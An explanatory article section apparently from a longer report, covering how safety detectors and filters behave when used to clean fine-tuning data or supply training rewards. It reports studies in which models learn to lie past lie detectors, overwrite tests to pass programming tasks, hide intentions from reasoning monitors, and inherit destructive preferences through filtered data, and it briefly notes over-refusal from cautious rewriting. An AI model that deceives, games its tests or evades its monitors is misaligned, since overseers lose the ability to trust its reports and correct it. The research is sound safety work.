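Flagged examples can be corrected instead of deleted. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and as many ordinary conversations. Epifano then either deleted some of the bad examples or had another model replace their answers with correct ones. The last column shows what share of the coherent answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

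| Change to the bad examples | Bad share of the training set | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28.5% |
| Delete a quarter | 43% | 26.8% |
| Delete a quarter and add as many correct answers to new medical questions | 37.5% | 23.1% |
| Correct a quarter | 37.5% | 19.5% |
| Delete half | 33% | 26.3% |
| Correct half | 25% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad examples produced a more misaligned model than correcting a quarter of them, even though deletion left a smaller share of bad examples in the data. The share of bad examples therefore doesn't fully predict what a model will learn. Correct answers on the same subject seem to counteract the remaining bad ones better than ordinary conversations do.

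The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to deletion. Epifano trained every model for the same number of steps, so the models with smaller datasets saw each remaining bad example more often. A filter that catches only half of the bad examples is also a poor one, and deletion might work much better if the filter caught 90%.

Correction also makes false alarms less harmful. If the filter wrongly flags a good answer about medication doses, the subject stays in the training set with a new answer instead of being removed. Under the cost rule, this justifies a lower threshold, just as a fallback to a weaker model did for Claude Fable 5. But correction helps only if the new answers are useful. Epifano told the rewriting model to give substantive advice instead of referring people to a doctor. A more cautious rewriting model could fill the training set with evasive answers and cause the over-refusal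 that correction was meant to prevent.

### Subliminal learning

A better classifier or a different threshold could have reduced the errors described so far. Neither would help with what Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that has no visible connection to that trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, as follows.

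1. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter removed every reply that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without mentioning cats.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal. It named cats much more often than before.

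*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that code and written reasoning can carry traits, as numbers can. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher model that preferred tigers passed on that preference by paraphrasing ordinary instructions and answers, even after strict filtering for meaning.

Harmful traits can also spread this way. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher that preferred destructive actions, such as deleting things. Students trained on records of its other work acquired the preference, even though the records had been filtered twice. A keyword filter first removed visible signs of the preference, and a language model then checked the remaining 1,200 records and removed one. The language model could recognise the behaviour, since it had correctly flagged all five destructive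 records that the researchers used to test it.

### Why no threshold helps

A filter for meaning gives a list of numbers from the cat-loving teacher the same score as a list from any other model. Its d′ is therefore zero, and the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Setting $h = f$ in the formula for the filtered set gives

$$\frac{\pi(1-h)}{\pi(1-h)+(1-\pi)(1-h)} = \pi$$

so the share of examples that carry the trait doesn't change. Lowering the threshold only makes the dataset smaller. If the teacher wrote all of the examples, the share stays at 100% until the filter has deleted everything.

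The data can still contain traces of the trait that the score misses. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a biased teacher produced each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. Training on these lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so number frequencies mattered less in OLMo.

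A single list gives little evidence about such frequencies, but 10,000 lists together may give a lot. Someone with a clean copy of the teacher model could compare its output with the whole suspect dataset, which is a different task from scoring each example. They would need to know which model to use for the comparison.

### When the effect disappears

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. Their theoretical explanation is that a teacher and student copied from the same model start with the same parameters, so training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output tends to move its parameters in the same direction as the teacher's moved. This can pass the trait to the student.

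Nief and colleagues found further conditions in which the effect vanished. They mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest with an intermediate number of added parameters and weak or absent with too few or too many. It disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. In one test, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, close to the 9% before training.

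They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. That conclusion is somewhat less reassuring now that Tang and colleagues have found transfer when training all the parameters of a Pythia model. They also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data and even architectures. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any comparison model, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among those students. When the starting parameters and the order of the training data differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. These models have only 160 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial models, so the exact rates may not apply to those.

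Choosing a teacher from another model family is therefore a sensible precaution when the training data is lists of numbers, but it is less reliable for ordinary text. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites work in which natural-language text carried a trait between different architectures.

A developer can also test the teacher for unwanted traits before using its output and record which model wrote each example. Testing can find only the traits that somebody thought to test for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to find other traits by examining the student's parameters instead of the data. The researchers fine-tune the student on several datasets from the same teacher and look for a parameter change that all of the datasets produce. Different tasks should teach different skills, so a shared change may come from a trait of the teacher.

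## Using a detector's verdict as a training reward

Fine-tuning on fixed examples gives a model answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program gives each one a reward, and training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more common. In preference learning, someone picks the better of two answers, and the model learns to write answers like the chosen ones. Many developers first train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices and then use its predictions as rewards.

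A detector can supply part of the reward, for instance by subtracting points from every answer it flags as a lie. Its errors then do more damage than when it filters fine-tuning data, where a missed violation leaves one bad example in the dataset. If the detector misses a violation when supplying the reward, the model is rewarded for it and learns to produce more answers like it, which the detector will probably miss too. A false alarm penalizes good conduct, whereas a filter would only have removed a good example.

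### When honesty pays

The following model is only an illustration. A violation earns $g$ points if the detector misses it and loses $p$ points if the detector catches it. Honest work earns $r$ points, or loses $p$ on a false alarm. With a hit rate of $h$ and a false-alarm rate of $f$, the average rewards are

$$\text{violation: } (1-h)\,g - h\,p \qquad\qquad \text{honest work: } (1-f)\,r - f\,p$$

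and honesty pays better when

$$h > \frac{g - r + f(r+p)}{g+p}$$

Suppose an undetected violation earns a reward of 2, unflagged honest work earns 1, and any flagged answer earns −1 instead. If the detector flags 5% of honest answers, it must catch more than 37% of violations for honest work to earn more on average than violations. If it flags 30% of honest answers, it must catch more than 53%, because false alarms lower the average reward for honest work. A heavier penalty lowers the required hit rate. If flagged answers earn −9 and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a hit rate of 14% is enough. However large the penalty, the hit rate must exceed the false-alarm rate.

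The cost rule depends on the base rate implicitly, but this formula doesn't depend on it at all. Someone screening live traffic has to take the frequency of harm as given, whereas in training the reward itself changes how often the model commits violations. The best threshold for training can therefore be quite different from the best one for screening. The average reward for honest work exceeds that for a violation by the most where the slope of the ROC curve is $(r+p)/(g+p)$, or two-thirds with the first set of numbers. The classifier with a d′ of 2 from the first section reaches that slope at a score of 0.8, where it catches 89% of violations and wrongly flags 21% of honest work. Its best threshold for screening rare harm was 3.3, where it catches only 10% of violations. If a developer used that threshold for the training reward, a violation would earn 1.7 points on average and honest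 work only 1.

Penalising honest answers at a false-alarm rate of 21% could teach the model to avoid whole subjects, much as an unbalanced fine-tuning set does. This calculation leaves out that harm.

### Errors the model can find

If violations and honest work get the same reward when the detector doesn't flag them, $g$ equals $r$ and the condition simplifies to $h > f$. Rad, Filom and colleagues derive the same condition in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) for a checker that marks answers right or wrong and makes random errors. As long as $h$ is greater than $f$, errors slow the model's progress without changing where it ends up. If the two are equal, the model learns nothing, and if $h$ is smaller, it gets worse. They saw the same switch from improving to getting worse when they used randomly corrupted rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs.

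That result is very forgiving only because the errors are random. A detector's errors usually follow a pattern, and a model rewarded for exploiting the pattern can learn it. In the next table, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 90% of the violations in a test set that contains two kinds of violation. The rewards are again 2, 1 and −1.

| | Share of test violations | Hit rate | Average reward |
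|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant violations | 90% | 98% | −0.94 |
| Subtle violations | 10% | 18% | 1.46 |
| All violations | 100% | 90% | −0.70 |
| Honest work | | | 0.90 |

At the detector's average hit rate, a violation lowers the model's expected reward. But the model doesn't have to commit violations in the same proportions as the test set. If it switches from blatant violations to subtle ones, the hit rate falls from 90% to 18% even though the detector hasn't changed. This is a spectrum effect in which the model itself determines the mix of cases. Whether the reward discourages violations therefore depends on the lowest hit rate among the kinds of violation the model can find.

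In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of training with imperfect checkers and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they sometimes also lower final accuracy. When a checker accepts wrong answers that the model can learn to produce, those answers may stall or ruin training, even if they are rare at first. A checker can also get worse because the model gets better. In one surveyed study, the share of wrong answers that a checker caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them grew stronger.

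Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. One version accepted any wrong answer that was close enough to the right one. Another accepted close answers only if they were wrong in one direction, either too high or too low. This second version made fewer errors at the start of training but produced a worse model, apparently because it rewarded missing in one direction. In another test, the checker accepted every answer that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi give the resulting accuracies as 64.3% for one word and 0.6% for another, compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker. The first word tended to appear in answers with sound reasoning, so the model kept reasoning, while the second appeared with made-up calculations.

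False alarms that followed a pattern did less damage. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving, but later than usual. The harm would be greater if a safety detector's false alarms led a model to avoid a subject instead of a language. Egashira and colleagues also note that a model can't learn a subject if the checker rejects everything in it.

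These were sums with planted errors, so they show what can happen and not how often it does with real detectors.

### Training with a lie detector

The rewards of 2, 1 and −1 come from *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025). Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 scenarios, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one scenario, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened lately.

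The experiment is based on a hypothetical company with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer the lies because they can't recognise them, while expensive labellers always recognise them. The procedure has four steps.

1. Expensive labellers mark 5% of the examples as truthful or deceptive. A simple classifier learns from these to recognise lies from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B.
2. This lie detector checks the remaining examples. Expensive labellers review the ones it flags, and cheap labellers judge the rest.
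3. The labellers, whom a formula simulates, choose between the two answers to each question. They choose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time and seldom choose a detected one.
4. The researchers train a model on these choices, then have GPT-4o count the lies in its answers to new questions.

An expensive labeller clears any truthful answer that the detector flags, so a false alarm wastes money but doesn't penalise the AI. Under a simple model of the incentives, training should therefore favour honesty once the detector's hit rate passes 33%, but the actual threshold was about twice as high.

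| Training method | Detector's hit rate | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (on-policy) | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO (on-policy) | 95% | 8% |
| DPO (off-policy) | 82% | 15% |

In on-policy training, the model learns from answers it has just written. Cundy and Gleave used a common on-policy method called GRPO, which compares several of the model's answers to the same question. When the detector's hit rate was below about 70%, the models lied in response to the overwhelming majority of questions, and the detector used in training hardly ever caught them. As with the blatant and subtle violations in the table, the likely reason for the gap between 33% and 70% is that the hit rate was measured on the lies in the dataset, while the model could write different ones.

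A small change in the threshold covered much of this range. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector caught about 68% of lies, which is at the edge of the region where models mostly lied. At 1%, it caught about 91%, and models trained at that level were mostly honest. Someone setting the threshold to save on expensive labels might well have chosen 0.1%.

Off-policy training uses answers collected beforehand. The method here, DPO, learns directly from fixed pairs of answers and their labels. Its models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic hit rates, and lying increased gradually as the detector got worse. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to the fact that a DPO model never tests its own lies against the detector during training. It learns roughly how often the labellers prefer lies, but not how to tailor a lie to the detector. The models may be less capable as a result, since DPO usually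 produces somewhat weaker models than on-policy methods do.

The third factor was the KL penalty, which penalises a model for drifting from the starting model. Developers normally use it to keep a model's writing from degenerating. With a hit rate of about 70%, a weak penalty gave around 90% undetected lies, and a strong enough one brought lying close to zero. At a hit rate of about 90%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. The penalty helps because the starting model is fairly honest, so it would presumably preserve dishonesty in a model that started out dishonest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that, in different experiments, models trained with a KL penalty still learned to cheat on their tasks, but their written reasoning was about solving the problem properly. Penalising a model for reasoning that a monitor flags can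 also teach it to conceal its intentions instead of changing them.

In the model that lied 93% of the time, nearly all answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many of the lies still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold after training could have caught many of these lies, though it would also have raised more false alarms. It may therefore be worth checking the whole distribution of scores after training, because the pass rate alone would not reveal a cluster of scores just under the threshold, which is a warning sign.

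Cundy and Gleave also tried a cheaper scheme that penalises flagged answers without having a labeller review them. Most models were honest at hit rates of 80% to 90%, but lying increased again above 90%, where false alarms became common. The incentive model doesn't predict this, because honesty still earns clearly more reward than lying at those rates. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the penalised truthful answers gave the reward model extra information about what the detector responds to. They call these results preliminary, and the increase at a 95% hit rate is due in large part to one model.

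The study covers one dataset and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and it found no clear trend by model size. A more accurate reward model raised the hit rate needed for honesty by around 15 percentage points, which suggests that the safe hit rate will rise as training methods improve. But detectors were slightly better on larger models, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

### Penalties for reward hacking

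Reward hacking means earning a reward through a flaw in the task instead of doing what the task's designer wanted. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model programming problems that it could either solve or pass by overwriting the tests. They penalised answers that a detector flagged. The detector was either a probe reading the model's internal activity or a larger language model acting as a judge. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, the model still ended up cheating in most training runs.

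They then replaced the real detectors with artificial ones that were given the correct answers but returned wrong verdicts at random. Artificial detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing cheating and at teaching the model to program. This is good evidence that random errors do less harm than systematic ones, especially since the real detectors were of a kind that developers might use.

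The rewards in this experiment also show why honest work has to be feasible. A program that passes receives 3.5 points, one that runs but fails receives 0.5, and a flag subtracts 3. If the detector is right 90% of the time on both honest and cheating answers, cheating averages $3.5 - 0.9\times 3 = 0.8$ points. A model that can solve 35% of the problems averages $0.5 + 0.35\times 3 - 0.1\times 3 = 1.25$ by trying honestly. At a 20% solve rate, about where this model started, honest attempts average 0.8, the same as cheating.

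Without a detector, the model ended up cheating in every run on the standard problems, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set where it could solve about half the problems at the start. A developer who can't improve the detector may therefore be able to reduce the model's incentive to cheat by giving it problems it can solve.

A detector's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how training turned out. Several judges scored about the same on a fixed test, but the model trained with the most capable judge solved 19.4% of new problems, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with the standard judge. In a second task, the model wrote biographies and could gain reward by inventing facts. A probe that caught 68% of violations in its own training data caught only about 30% of those that emerged during the model's training.

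Heavier penalties suppressed cheating better but put more pressure on the model to adapt to the detector. In the most extreme case, when the penalty grew with the detector's score and had twice the weight of the reward for a correct program, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. The researchers also tried dropping flagged answers from training without penalising them. With probes, this kept the model from changing its internal activity to suit the detector, though the model still learned the cheats that the probe had missed from the start. Dropping flagged answers did not help with judges.

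Wong and colleagues recommend a threshold with a high hit rate even if it causes many false alarms, which agrees with the simple incentive model. A lower threshold, combined with easier problems and a more capable judge, completely stopped the model from inventing facts in the biography task. In a medical advice task, the same changes cut the model's agreement with patients' wrong guesses to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. The best version with a probe barely helped with biographies, so these guidelines are useful but don't guarantee success.

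### Keeping away from the threshold

A model that loses points only when a filter blocks it may learn to write answers that score just below the filter's threshold, where the filter is least reliable. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, propose a method called Boundary Guidance that rewards answers for scoring far from the threshold on either side. If $t$ is the filter's score and $u$ is a reward model's rating of helpfulness, the reward is

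$$R = u + |t - 0.5|$$

The justification for this is a short theorem. At the best threshold, blocking an answer and letting it through are equally good. Blocking becomes more worthwhile as the score rises above the threshold, and letting the answer through does as the score falls below it. The model and filter together therefore do worst on answers right at the threshold, and a clearly harmful answer is better than a doubtful one because the filter will stop it.

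Ball and Haupt trained four models on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then rated what users would see, counting a blocked answer as harmless but useless.

| Model | Harm score before | Harm score after | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
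| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

Harm fell for all four models, which suggests fewer misses. Helpfulness rose slightly or did not change significantly, so the models probably didn't reduce harm by raising more false alarms. These measures are indirect, since the ratings don't count misses or false alarms separately.

The method is less reliable without the helpfulness term. When the reward was based only on distance from the threshold, the three larger models still did well, but the smallest began to refuse nearly everything, and its helpfulness score on harmless questions fell from 3.14 to 1.24. When two smaller guard models replaced Llama Guard 2, the 7-billion-parameter model also became less harmful but much less helpful.

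A more basic weakness is that the reward favors confident scores even when they are wrong, so a harmful answer that the filter scores at 0.01 earns nearly the full bonus. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that the method could produce more of any harm about which the filter is confidently wrong, and guard models are often overconfident. The theorem also assumes that the threshold is optimal, but the experiments used the default of 0.5. The ratings cover the model and filter together, so they don't show how the model would behave without the filter.

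### Whether to train on a detector at all

Some safety researchers would keep detectors out of training entirely, so that a clean result after training is still informative. The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues for this with a hypothetical example. A developer has a list of training methods, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that has the intended goals. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass.

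If the developer penalises the model during training for failing the test, a misaligned model will probably just learn that small change. A pass then leaves the chance that the model is aligned at 10%. Suppose the developer instead runs the test only after training, discards any model that fails and starts again with another method. By Bayes' theorem, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

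Getting that improvement would take between five and six complete training runs on average, because only 18% of models would pass. The improvement also depends on the methods succeeding or failing independently. A commenter on the essay objects that alignment may be easy, so that most methods work, or hard, so that almost none do. The essay concedes that the test isn't very useful unless some of the methods work. If just 1% do, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2%.

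A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training already rewards many things correlated with alignment. On this view, developers can't avoid training on some of these measures, so they have to decide which to train on and which to hold in reserve.

The essay calls training on a detector "doomed", which is too strong. When Cundy and Gleave used a detector with a 95% hit rate to help label the training data, the resulting model lied 8% of the time, compared with 22% for Llama before this training. The detector affected that model only through the labels. But their other results support the essay's main worry. The model that lied in 93% of its answers would have passed inspection by the detector used to train it, so that detector can't also serve as the final check.

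Cundy and Gleave recommend training only with detectors that catch more than 90% of relevant lies, preferably off-policy and with a strong KL penalty, and reserving other detectors to look for signs of adaptation. This seems the best-supported policy for now, provided that the reserve detectors make different mistakes from the ones used in training. A second language model may not meet that condition. In Wong and colleagues' programming task, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges, which the model had never trained against, fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers.

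Expert review of a random sample is a more robust check, because a model can't learn which answers the experts will review. The experts' verdicts could even supply the reward. In Cundy and Gleave's main example, the company pays for 54,600 expensive labels on 120,000 answers. If those labels were assigned at random, they would catch about 46% of lies. That is less than a good detector would catch, but more than the 33% at which honesty starts to earn the model more reward than lying. This works only because half of the answers in the example are lies. If 1% were, a detector with an 80% hit rate and 1% false alarms would send about 1.8% of answers to the experts and still catch 80% of the lies it was tested on. The same number of random checks would catch only 1.8% of lies, far too few to make honesty the better-rewarded choice, but they could still help show whether the detector has stopped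 working.
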